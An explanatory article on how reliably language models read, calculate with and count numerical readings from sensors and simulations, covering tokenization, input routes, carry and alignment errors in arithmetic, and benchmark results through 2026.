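# How reliably language models handle numbers from sensors and simulations

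## What does a language model receive when it is given measurements?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that takes in text and generates text in reply. People now also use these models to read counts from a radiation detector, summarise a pump's log, or say whether a computer simulation has gone wrong. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) names finance, healthcare and environmental monitoring as fields that increasingly rely on the models for automated decisions. How far anyone can trust the answers depends first on what the model receives, which is often not the measurements as the instrument recorded them.

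### Tokens, the context window and reasoning tokens

A language model receives measurements as tokens, which OpenAI describes as commonly occurring sequences of characters. The word "the" is a single token, while "tokenization" splits into "token" and "ization". In English, a token averages about four characters. Spaces and punctuation count as well, and the split varies between models, according to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*. A long number usually becomes several tokens. One model may receive 101325, standard air pressure in pascals, as 101 and 325, and another as six single digits. These splits are one reason models get digits wrong.

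Each token has an ID number, and each ID has a list of numbers called an embedding. Microsoft's *Understanding tokens* explains that the embedding depends on how often the token appears with other tokens or in contexts similar to theirs. For the token 432, the model therefore receives a list of numbers that reflects the texts in which 432 appeared, not the quantity as a calculator would store it.

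The model produces its answer one token at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The model produces digits the same way, without a separate arithmetic unit, and each digit becomes part of the text it uses to compute everything that follows.

The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic, which makes Claude, compares it to working memory in its guide *Context windows* and counts the model's own response as part of it. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the model, which headed the firm's ranking in November 2026, has a window of 1 million tokens. That is roughly 750,000 English words. But Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, so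 a model may not be able to use a log well even if it fits in the window.

Many current models also generate reasoning tokens, intermediate text in which the model can work step by step before it answers. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models across 28 scientific disciplines, describes reasoning as generating a step-by-step account of how to solve a problem. This helps with arithmetic. A model adding ten numbers can write down a running total after each one, so that every subtotal is in the text for the next step. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a single answer may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. These tokens take up space in the context window, and the company's programming interface does not show them, though it can return a summary. Someone who receives a wrong total from such a model therefore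 usually cannot find the step where the sum went wrong.

### What the data look like

A radiation detector registers particles and reports how many arrived in each interval. These counts are whole numbers, and they scatter even when nothing has changed. If a steady source gives N counts a minute on average, individual readings typically stray from that average by about the square root of N. With an average of 411, about two readings in three will fall between 391 and 431. Here are twenty invented readings from a Geiger counter, one per minute:

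| Minutes | Counts in each minute |
|---|---|
| 13:50 to 13:59 | 412, 388, 437, 405, 431, 379, 419, 396, 441, 402 |
| 14:00 to 14:09 | 428, 451, 409, 446, 433, 398, 462, 422, 417, 454 |

A time series is a set of readings in time order, and a multi-channel time series records several quantities side by side. A line in a pump's log might be `14:00:05,71.3,2.41,0.08`, which gives the time, the bearing temperature in degrees Celsius, the pressure in bar and the vibration in millimetres per second. Engineers often want to know how the channels move together, for instance whether vibration rose before temperature did. At one line per second, a day's log has 86,400 lines.

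A simulator calculates what a physical system would do. Its output is often a table with one row per run, such as "run 17, cell size 0.5 mm, peak temperature 1143.7 K, residual 3.2e-07". The residual measures how far the solution is from satisfying the equations, and 3.2e-07 means 0.00000032. If a model misreads e-07 as e-01, it gets only one character wrong, but the residual becomes a million times too large and a run that had settled on a solution looks like it failed.

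Many instruments and simulators save their results in binary files, which store numbers as bytes instead of digits. The count 411, as a 16-bit whole number, is stored as two bytes with the values 1 and 155. Neither byte stands for a printable character, so pasting the file into a prompt gives the model nothing it can use. A program has to decode the file, and its author has to know the file's layout, because reading the same two bytes in the wrong order gives 39,681.

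### Four routes into the model

The simplest method is to paste the numbers into the prompt as text, which is called raw context. Some researchers reformat the numbers first. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) gives an example in which the series [1.0, 20, 0.33] becomes "1 0 0 , 2 0 0 0 , 0 3 3". The conversion keeps two decimal places, drops the decimal point and puts a space between digits so that the model receives each digit separately.

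Text preserves every digit but takes many tokens. The line from the pump log has 24 characters with its line break, or 6 tokens by the rule of thumb for English, and numbers usually need more tokens than prose of the same length. A day of that log therefore takes more than half a million tokens, over half of a 1-million-token window. *KairosVL* (2026) tested commercial models and found that even a few hours of half-minute readings took a prohibitive number of tokens. The models also copied long stretches of the data into their reasoning, sometimes until they hit the response length limit.

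Plotting a long series of readings reduces the number of tokens. Many current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, accept images, and in *KairosVL* a chart of 5400 by 1800 pixels takes only around 1,500 tokens, however many readings it shows. But the plot loses detail. A day of the pump log drawn across those 5400 pixels puts 16 readings in each column of pixels. The model receives the shape of the curve, and the only digits are those on the axes.

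The third route is a learned encoder, a neural network that turns a stretch of signal into internal vectors of the kind the language model already uses for words. *TsLLM* (2025) joins an encoder and a decoder for time series to an existing language model. *TimeSense* (2025) places the encoded pieces of the signal among the text tokens, where the series appeared in the original input. Such designs are partly motivated by a 2024 result from Merrill and colleagues, summarised in *Lotus* (2026), that strong language models remain unreliable when they receive a time series directly as text. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more basic mismatch. Text divides naturally into words and sentences, but a stream of sensor data has no built-in boundaries between tokens. The encoder route requires a language model trained together with its encoder.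 Claude Fable 5.2 takes text and images, so its users cannot give it a signal this way.

Finally, the measurements can stay in a file. In this approach, called code execution, the model writes a program, a computer runs it on the file, and the model reads the output. For example, PHIA, which *TimeSRL* (2026) lists among the uses of language models on sensor data, analyses readings from wearable devices by running code and looking up information. Binary files don't need to be converted beforehand, and file size hardly matters, since a program that averages a whole day of readings prints one line. But the model knows nothing about the data beyond the program's output. If a faulty sensor repeated the same value for an hour from 14:20, the model couldn't notice unless the program checked for repeated values.

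People also mix these routes. Rechtorík and colleagues compared a model given the raw numbers, a model that queried the data with Python code, and a model that had both. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* includes a version in which the model gets both the digits and a plot of the same series.

### One question, four jobs

Suppose someone gives a model the Geiger readings and asks, "Did the count rate rise after 14:00?" Answering correctly requires four separate tasks.

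Reading means getting the twenty values right and assigning each to the right minute. A model that turns 462 into 426 or puts the 14:00 value in the earlier group has failed at reading, whatever it does next.

Calculating means getting the right answer to a given arithmetic problem. The ten counts before 14:00 add up to 4,110 and the ten from 14:00 onwards to 4,320, a difference of 210, or about 5%. By the square-root rule, the uncertainty (standard deviation) of that difference is the square root of 4,110 + 4,320, or about 92, so the difference is 2.3 standard deviations.

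A model must choose a calculation before doing any of this arithmetic, and it can choose badly even if it gets every digit right. It might compare the last reading before 14:00 with the first one after it, 402 against 428, and report a rise of 26 counts. The subtraction is correct, but the uncertainty of a difference between two single readings of this size is about 29, so the comparison is almost no evidence of a real rise. Comparing the ten-minute totals is better, and using a longer stretch of data before 14:00 would be better again.

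A steady source would produce a gap of at least 2.3 standard deviations, in either direction, about once in 45 tries. That is decent evidence of a rise, and a plant operator might reasonably send someone to look at the source, though particle physicists conventionally want five standard deviations before they announce a discovery. How to interpret the gap also depends on facts that are not in the table. For example, the detector's supply voltage may have drifted, or somebody may have picked 14:00 as the dividing line only after looking at the numbers, in which case the one-in-45 figure no longer holds.

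The route determines which of these jobs the model has to do itself. When the numbers are pasted in as text, the model does all four. When they are plotted, it reads them by estimating heights on the chart. With code execution, the program does the reading and calculating, provided it is correct, but the model still chooses the calculation and makes the final judgement. The outputs that Rechtorík and colleagues examined fit this division. Their coding agents could select appropriate statistical tests but often missed important nuances, and models given the raw numbers could sometimes reach the right conclusion with a rough estimate.

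A test that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish between these jobs. Ferdinan and colleagues cite a reasoning model that reached 95% accuracy in medical diagnosis while 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect. With the Geiger readings, a model could similarly misread two values, use the wrong comparison and still answer "yes".

### When is a number close enough?

Researchers who test models on numerical questions need a rule for what counts as correct, and two rules are common. Exact match accepts only the exactly correct number. Asked how many of the twenty readings are above 440, a model has to answer 5, and an answer of 4 scores no better than an answer of 40. Relative tolerance accepts any answer within a stated percentage of the correct value:

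|answer − correct value| ÷ |correct value| ≤ tolerance

The average count after 14:00 is 432.0, so a tolerance of 5% accepts everything from 410.4 to 453.6.

Exact match suits counts but is strict for estimates, where the last digit rarely matters. Relative tolerance is more lenient, but it can accept an answer that misses the change the user wants to know about. The average before 14:00 was 411.0. If a model averaged the wrong ten minutes and gave that figure for the later period, the 5% rule would mark it correct, even though the answer would show no rise. Whether a tolerance is reasonable depends on the size of the effect, and a score is hard to interpret without its tolerance.

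Small errors do more damage here than in prose because they are harder to notice. In prose, a wrong letter usually produces something that is not a word, and a wrong word often clashes with the rest of its sentence, so a reader will notice the error or can at least guess what the writer meant. But almost any string of digits is a legitimate number. If a model reads 462 as 426, the new value is still plausible beside the neighbouring readings. This is a silent error, a wrong result with no sign that it is wrong. In the Geiger example, it lowers the later total from 4,320 to 4,284 and the difference from 2.3 standard deviations to 1.9. Many scientists treat 1.96 as the minimum for calling a difference statistically significant, so swapping two digits in one of the twenty readings is enough to make a significant difference appear insignificant.

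## Why do models get digits wrong, and how often?

Language models get far fewer calculations wrong than they did in 2025, and the strongest now multiply 20-digit numbers correctly. Errors still occur in smaller models, in very long calculations, and when models answer without writing out the steps. Part of the problem is that software splits numbers into tokens before the model runs.

### How tokens cut up a number

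A tokeniser splits text into tokens. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, describes the one GPT-5 uses. It groups a number's digits in threes from the left, and any one or two digits left over form a shorter token at the end.

| Number | Tokens | Value of the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1234567 | 123, 456, 7 | 1,230,000 |
| 234567 | 234, 567 | 234,000 |

When a tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 234567 becomes 234 and 567. The two numbers share their last six digits but no tokens. Someone adding them on paper would write 234567 under the last six digits of 1234567, but the model has to align the token 567 with the end of 456 and the separate 7. The same problem arises when a detector's running total passes a million, because 999998 becomes 999 and 998, while 1000003 becomes 100, 000 and 3.

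Commas realign the groups of digits, so 1,234,567 and 234,567 both break at the thousands. Bie and colleagues note that Singh and Strouse found in 2024 that such separators made GPT-4 more accurate. Claude Opus 4.1 probably groups digits in threes, since Anthropic's token counter adds one token for every three digits, but Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3 give each digit its own token.

Some models have also stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, which Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, attributes to how the numbers are split into tokens. The number 9.11 often becomes "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9", and 11 is larger than 9. A model that made this mistake on a pressure log would report a rise when the reading had fallen from 9.9 to 9.11 bar. Some models are more prone to this mistake than others. In Ni's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed accurate on much longer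 decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 did.

### Vectors that need not follow size

A token's embedding, or vector, reflects the texts in which the token appeared, so the vectors of 410, 411 and 412 need not fall in numerical order. Ni cites xVal, a 2023 project on number encoding, which projected the vectors of successive whole numbers onto a few main directions and found the numbers out of order. The later stages of a network partly make up for this. Other researchers have estimated a number's size from a model's intermediate results, although the signal is noisy.

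Training text adds to the problem. According to Ni, the numbers in it are mostly round numbers, common dates and small whole numbers, while long numbers and scientific notation are rare. A model has therefore been trained much less on values like a peak temperature of 1143.7 or a residual of 3.2e-07 than on the number 100.

### The first digit comes before the carries

People add from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. A model writes its answer from left to right, so if it answers straight away, it has to work out every carry internally before it writes anything. For example, 412 + 587 = 999 but 412 + 588 = 1000, so whether the answer starts with 9 or 1 depends on the units digits. If the model can use reasoning tokens, it can add the units first, write down the carry and work leftwards as a person would.

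Some sums are harder than others for this reason. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, describe a measure that Wen and colleagues call the carry potential. For any digit of the answer, it adds up what the columns to its right contribute:

carry potential = (sum of the digits one column to the right) ÷ 10 + (sum of the digits two columns to the right) ÷ 100 + …

Rounding the carry potential down to a whole number gives the carry. For the hundreds digit of 412 + 588, the tens digits add up to 9 and the units digits to 10, so the carry potential is 0.9 + 0.10 = 1.00 and the carry is 1. For 412 + 587, it is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99 and the carry is 0. Wen and colleagues propose that a model works with a slightly noisy version of this value. An error of 0.01 could then make the model carry a 1 in 412 + 587 and give an answer that starts with 1 instead of the correct 999. In 412 + 233, the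 carry potential is 0.45, so the same error doesn't change the carry. The errors they observed in ten-digit sums clustered where the carry potential was close to a whole number.

### What researchers have found inside the models

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a trained network, for example by changing an intermediate value and recording how the answer changes. Bolton and colleagues summarise several such studies of addition. Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that models represent numbers partly as waves. A wave that repeats every ten numbers works like a clock hand. It is in the same position for 411, 421 and 431, so it gives the last digit but not the size of the number. A much slower wave separates 400 from 600 but barely distinguishes 411 from 412. In the models Zhou and colleagues examined, some layers used slow waves to estimate the size of the answer and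 others used fast waves to get its exact digits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers along a helix, a shape that combines a line with a circle, and add two numbers by combining their helices. Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that receive 347 as one token, so these models still have access to the individual digits. Nikankin and colleagues, cited by Bie and colleagues, found that Llama models add using several independent, flawed mechanisms that together push the model towards the right answer, rather than a single procedure.

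If a model estimates size and exact digits separately, its wrong answers should often be near misses. Bolton and colleagues saw this in multiplication. They gave five small open models 16,991 products, from single digits up to three digits times four, and allowed only a few tokens for each answer. The best model got 60.8% right. The wrong answers of one model, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. In the highest columns, most errors were off by one. The odd-or-even pattern was strong only in that model, weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma. Wrong products like these are hard to spot because a rough mental estimate won't catch an error of 1%, and a check with a 5% relative tolerance would usually accept them.

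### Why multiplication is hard to learn

Multiplication requires a model to keep track of more intermediate results than addition does. To get the thousands digit of 1234 × 5678, a model has to add four products of digits, 1×8 + 2×7 + 3×6 + 4×5 = 60, and then the 6 carried over from the columns to the right. The total is 66, so the digit is 6 and another 6 is carried to the next column. The model has to keep intermediate results like these available while it writes other digits. Researchers call this a long-range dependency.

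UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes how Xiaoyan Bai, Chenhao Tan and their collaborators trained small networks to multiply two four-digit numbers. With standard training, networks of two to twelve layers got less than 1% right. A network reached 100% when the researchers trained it with written steps and then gradually removed them, so that it had to do the steps internally. They could read running sums from the internal values of this network but not from those of the failed ones. A two-layer network reached 99% when they added a training objective that rewarded it for keeping track of the running sum. Their paper, *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), concludes that standard training does not lead networks to learn the right long-range dependencies.

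*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the long-range dependency that makes multiplication difficult for models comes from receiving numbers as a single line of text, not from multiplication itself. On a two-dimensional grid, as in long multiplication on paper, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. The two accounts disagree about where the dependency comes from, but both imply that making a network bigger would not solve the problem. Neither result shows that large commercial models cannot multiply, because the networks tested were small, trained on one task, and unable to write out their working. Several commercial models have since multiplied much longer numbers correctly.

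### Shifted numbers and missed carries

Bie and colleagues give the fullest account of how large models fail at plain addition. They drew 100 pairs of random numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits, 10,000 sums in all, and asked "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They ignored commas and counted a response as correct if it gave the right sum, even if it then replaced that sum with another.

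In tests, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Gemma 3 27B all became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, though they sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code.

Most of the errors fell into two types. One type is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted left or right. For example, the correct sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass that test about once in 50,000 times.

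In a close-carry error, the model either carries a one from a column that adds up to exactly 9 or fails to carry from a column that adds up to exactly 10, where each sum includes any carry from the right. An answer to 10 + 19 that begins with a 3 is a close-carry error, and so is an answer to 11 + 19 that begins with a 2. Bie and colleagues looked only at the leftmost wrong digit, since one mistake can affect the digits that follow.

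| Model | Share of errors that were misalignments or close carries | More common type | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | close carry | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | misalignment | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | misalignment | 1 |

For the other three models the share ranged from 55.6% to 77.5%. The remaining errors included runaway answers at least 50% longer than the correct sum, some of them thousands of digits long.

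For longer numbers, GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, because its tokeniser groups digits in threes. A 60-digit number splits into 20 full three-digit tokens, but a 61-digit number has one digit left over, and GPT-5 made more mistakes on numbers with such a short token. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also rose and fell in steps of three digits, and these two models most often shifted a number by three places. The models with one digit per token showed no such pattern and usually shifted a number by one place.

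But the models with one token per digit made more misalignment errors overall than those with three-digit tokens. Longer tokens may help a model keep its place, perhaps because a 60-digit number then has 20 tokens to line up instead of 60. If so, the harm from three-digit tokens comes from mixing tokens of different lengths.

### How small error rates add up

Bie and colleagues also asked whether a model that gets one close carry wrong is likely to get the others wrong too. They compared the errors with a simple formula. If a model has the same chance p of failing at each close carry, and a sum contains n of them, then

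probability of a correct sum = (1 − p)ⁿ

They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many of those carries each model got right before its first failure. The counts often followed the formula closely, most of all for Gemma 3. Several models did better at the last close carry than the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out misalignment, so it fits Claude Opus 4.1 better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

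When two long random numbers are added, about 19% of columns are close carries, meaning that they total 9 or 10. About half of all columns receive a carry from the right. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 9 add up to 8, 10 add up to 9, and 9 add up to 10. A column therefore totals 9 with probability ½ × 10% + ½ × 9% = 9.5%, and it totals 10 with the same probability.

A sum of two 20-digit numbers has about 3.8 close carries. If the chance p of getting each one wrong is 0.02, the chance of a correct answer is 0.98^3.8, or about 93%. A sum of two 100-digit numbers has about 19 close carries, and the chance of a correct answer falls to 68%.

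Sensor readings are much shorter than 100 digits, but adding many of them creates just as many chances to fail. For example, adding the ten Geiger counts before 14:00 takes nine additions, with five close carries in total. With p = 0.02, the model gets the total of 4,110 right about 90% of the time.

The first addition, 412 + 388, has two of the five carries. If the model misses the carry into the hundreds, it writes 700 instead of 800 and ends up with 4,010. The rise after 14:00 then looks like 310 counts instead of 210, or 3.4 standard deviations instead of 2.3, which makes a borderline result look convincing.

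### How later models did with more room to reason

The models in *AI-rithmetic* date from 2024 and 2025. In August 2026, Ni published tests of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. The main test used Number Cookbook, a 2024 benchmark of 17 basic tasks, such as adding, comparing, converting between formats and picking out a digit. Its problems use whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. Ni separated problems with short numbers, of lengths common in training data, from problems with longer ones, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly.

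| Model | Short numbers | Long numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

All the models did worse on long numbers, but Gemini 3 lost very little at its high reasoning setting. Extra reasoning raised its score on long numbers from 63.4% to 85.0%, and used about 21 times as many tokens per question on average (6,247, up from 293). Scores on long numbers rose by 28.7 percentage points for tasks that require a procedure, such as arithmetic, but by only 9.3 points for tasks that depend on reading a number correctly, such as comparing two values. This fits the explanation above, since reasoning tokens let a model write out its carries but do not change how the tokeniser splits the input.

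On short numbers, Gemini scored about six points lower at the high setting. Ni interprets this as overthinking, in which extra steps introduce new mistakes into easy problems. But at the minimal setting, Gemini's visible answers averaged 169 tokens, far more than a number needs. It was probably writing out some of its working, so the comparison isn't quite between reasoning and no reasoning.

Other results in the survey are harder to trust. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school word problems in which researchers can change the numbers while keeping the story. The 2024 paper that introduced it found that changing only the numbers lowered many models' scores, and that adding an irrelevant detail cut some by up to 65%. In Ni's tests, GPT-5.4 scored 96.8% on the main version, Claude Opus 4.6 75.7% and Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning 26.4%. Yet Claude's score rose to 85.5% on a version that should be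 harder because it adds a clause to each problem.

NumericBench, which tests whether models can find and use numbers in text, tables and lists, gave similarly uneven results. On one set of tasks with lists of 100 numbers, GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.9%. Ni also notes that leading models score above 95% on the word problems that GSM-Symbolic is based on. Weak arithmetic alone can't easily explain this pattern, but the wording of the prompts or answers in a format that the scoring did not recognise could. The survey's reference for NumericBench still carries a reminder to verify the author list before submission, which suggests a hasty final check. The gain from extra reasoning is more trustworthy, because it compares one model at two settings on the same benchmark.

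### Two everyday tests that disagree

*LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test updated in June 2026, reports much better results. Each model attempts seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32 and Amazon Nova 2 Lite got only 10. As of May 2025, no model had solved the nine-digit problem.

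Part of that improvement may not be real. The author's JavaScript program rounded the 18-digit answer to the hardest problem, because ordinary JavaScript numbers hold only about 16 digits exactly. The test therefore checked the 2025 models against a slightly wrong answer, and the author did not rerun them after correcting it. Seven problems with such regular digits are also a narrow test, and some of the answers probably appear in training text. Still, a model that could not multiply would be very unlikely to get 35 out of 35.

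In October 2025, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues found much lower scores on everyday calculations in *The ORCA Benchmark*. They asked five chatbots 500 questions on subjects such as finance, health and physics. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 63.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowest, at 45.2%. The researchers attributed 34.7% of the errors to rounding or precision and 33.4% to calculation. ChatGPT-5, for instance, gave the odds of matching five of six lottery balls drawn from 76 as 1 in 401,397 instead of 1 in 520,521, because it miscounted the possible draws.

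Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which required an answer to match the benchmark's displayed result to the last digit. Gemini calculated a body mass index of 31.874 and wrote 31.8 instead of 31.9, which counted as wrong. Rounding mistakes made up 39.2% of Grok 4's errors, and counting those answers as correct would raise its score from 62.8% to about 77%.

Some questions test the choice of calculation as well as the arithmetic. One question was how much a 35-year-old with $40,000 will have at 67 after saving $500 a month at 7% a year. The reference answer of $1,009,919.76 treats the deposits as one payment of $6,000 at the end of each year. Grok 4 answered $1,056,211.38. The researchers point to a mistake in its compound interest on the $40,000, but that mistake accounts for only about $48 of the $46,000 difference. The rest comes from how Grok handled the monthly deposits, and the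 question can be read in more than one way. Grok's answer would have counted as correct with a relative tolerance of 5%.

### What is solved

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) compared ten language models on 220 problems in October 2026. The problems were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, with 20 problems at each length. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. Their only errors were in sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, got between 149 and 199. They failed mostly because they reached their limit of 32,768 tokens before finishing.

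The strongest models can reliably do arithmetic with a few numbers of the size that instruments produce, as long as they have room to work through the steps. GPT-6.1 Sol made no mistakes on the 180 problems outside the two longest groups, though that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.7%. Its three wrong sums, all in the two longest groups, were complete answers in the same form as the correct ones, so a reader would have no warning that they were wrong.

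Newer models have reached a similar level on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models without tools on 544 easy questions, chosen because earlier models had got them wrong at least once. The paper grouped the questions into sets of four similar ones and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra managed this for 98.3% of the sets, Gemini 4 Neon for 97.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 for 83.3%. Only 3 of these 40 sets are arithmetic, and the others include sorting and reversing text, so the scores do not show how often each model gets a sum wrong.

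In the same study, the reasoning setting strongly affected some models' accuracy. At its lowest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 14 reasoning tokens per question instead of 204, and its score on these tasks fell from 98.3% to 57.2%. Gemini 4 Neon lost less than two points. On the arithmetic sets alone, the 18 models scored an average of 19.6 points higher at their highest settings than at their lowest. Someone who picks a fast, cheap setting to process a log may therefore get much less accurate arithmetic than a model's best scores suggest.

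Small models also make mistakes when they copy their own results. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 failures in simple text procedures, nearly all from the smallest models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right answer step by step, then wrote a different one at the end.

Even a very low error rate matters when a calculation has thousands of steps. The 40 longest sums in Mohsenvand's test contain nearly 5,000 close carries. If GPT-6.1 Sol's three errors were all missed close carries, its p was about 0.0006, roughly 30 times lower than the 0.02 used above. At that rate, it would get the total of the ten Geiger counts right 99.7% of the time. But adding up an hour of three-digit readings, one per second, takes 3,599 additions with about 2,050 close carries. If the model did them all itself at the same error rate, it would get the total right only about 29% of the time.

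## Why do models lose track in long runs of readings?

Suppose a physicist wants to know whether a sample is radioactive. A detector counts particles in twelve 10-second intervals without the sample, to measure the background radiation present everywhere, and then in twelve more with the sample in front of it.

| | Counts in each 10 seconds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 98, 104, 91, 107, 100, 95, 110, 102, 89, 99, 105, 100 | 1,200 |
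| With the sample | 112, 103, 118, 109, 121, 97, 115, 108, 111, 104, 116, 106 | 1,320 |

The total with the sample is 120 higher. Whether that difference means anything depends on how much such totals vary by chance. Radioactive decays happen independently at a steady average rate, so their counts follow the Poisson distribution, whose variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean. If we divide the two minutes into n very short slices, each with a tiny probability p of containing a count, the total has mean n × p and variance n × p × (1 − p). Because 1 − p is almost 1, the variance almost equals the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which gives the square-root rule from the Geiger example.

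The variances of two independent totals add, so the uncertainty of the difference is √(1,200 + 1,320) = 50.2, as in the Geiger example. The excess is 120 ÷ 50.2 = 2.4 standard deviations. A steady count rate would produce a difference at least this large about once in 60 tries. Now suppose a language model adds up the readings but skips the third one taken with the sample, 118, or counts it twice.

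| What the model adds up | Total with the sample | Excess | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve readings | 1,320 | 120 | 2.4 |
| Skips 118 | 1,202 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Counts 118 twice | 1,438 | 238 | 4.6 |

Skipping the reading makes the sample look harmless. Counting it twice gives a result that would occur by chance less than once in 250,000 tries. Every addition can be correct in both cases, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake. The error is large because the sample adds only about 10 counts to each reading, while a whole reading is about 110, so losing one reading cancels the sample's contribution to eleven others.

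When a model skips a reading, the error in the average depends on whether the model also leaves that reading out of the count. If it skips 118 and divides by 11, it gets 109.3, close to the correct 110. If it still divides by 12, it gets 100.2, and the sample again seems to have no effect.

### Why a running total is hard to keep

A computer program adds up a list using two variables, one for the total so far and one for its position in the list. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, has neither. It processes the prompt in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every token take in information from earlier tokens as a weighted average. An average does not record how many items went into it, so the average of twelve identical items is the same as the average of thirteen.

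Averaging causes a different problem when counting the distinct items in a log. Song, Yin and colleagues point out in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) that a user who appears twice should count once, but the second appearance usually changes the average.

Models can still count short lists, because tokens also carry information about their position and training can produce something like an internal counter. But that counter may not work at every length. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues, who argue that transformers have no built-in mechanism for counting without limit, and that tokenisers make counting harder when they blur the boundaries between items.

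With reasoning tokens, a model can write down the running total instead: 112, 215, 333, 442 and so on for the readings with the sample. It still has to find its place in the list before every step. After 333, it must add 109, not 118 again or 121. If it skips 118, it writes 112, 215, 324, 445 and ends at 1,202. The only visible sign of the error is that there are eleven subtotals instead of twelve.

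Repeated values should make it harder to find the right place. The background list contains 100 twice, so a model that looks for the reading after 100 has two places to look. A detector that took such readings all day would produce 8,640, of which about 340 would be exactly 100.

### How far models can count

Counting identical items tests a model's ability to keep track of a list and requires no difficult arithmetic. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan gave each of 126 model variants a list such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many times the letter appeared.

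The test adjusts the length of its lists to how well the model counts. It starts with 16 lists of random lengths from 26 to 38 items, within 20% of 32. If the model's average error is below 5% of 32, the next lists are longer. A model that ignored the lists and always answered 32 would be off by about 10% on average and would fail. Once the model fails, the test tries lengths between the longest it passed and the shortest it failed. Dai and Fan call the resulting limit the model's counting capacity.

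Every model could count only up to a limit, which was far below the length of its context window. The test allowed an average error of up to 5%, so models could pass without counting exactly. Claude Opus 4 had the highest capacity, 2,176 items, and at that length it could have been off by more than 100 on average and still passed.

*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026), a revised version of the paper, used a stricter test on 205 models. The test covered every length in turn, starting from one item, and accepted only the exact number. Capacity now meant the length at which a model stopped being right more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

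| Model | May test: average error below 5% | Revised test: exact more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2,176 | 580 to 627 |
| GPT-5.4 | 608 | 174 to 208 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 352 | 518 |
| GPT-5 | 112 | 101 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 50 |

The ranges cover runs with reasoning on and off. These figures are rough, as Gemini's higher score on the stricter test suggests. Dai and Fan found that two runs of the revised test on the same model could differ by 20% to 30%. Models also made occasional mistakes well below their capacity. In 284 of 296 measurements, a model gave a wrong answer at one length and a correct one at a longer length.

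Newer models do not always count further. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 620 items, but Opus 4.7 reached only about 157 and Opus 5 between 132 and 179. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 95. The median limit rose from 27 items for models released in 2024 to 56 for those released in 2026, while their median context window grew from 128,000 tokens to a million. The revised test did not include GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models, so their limits could be higher.

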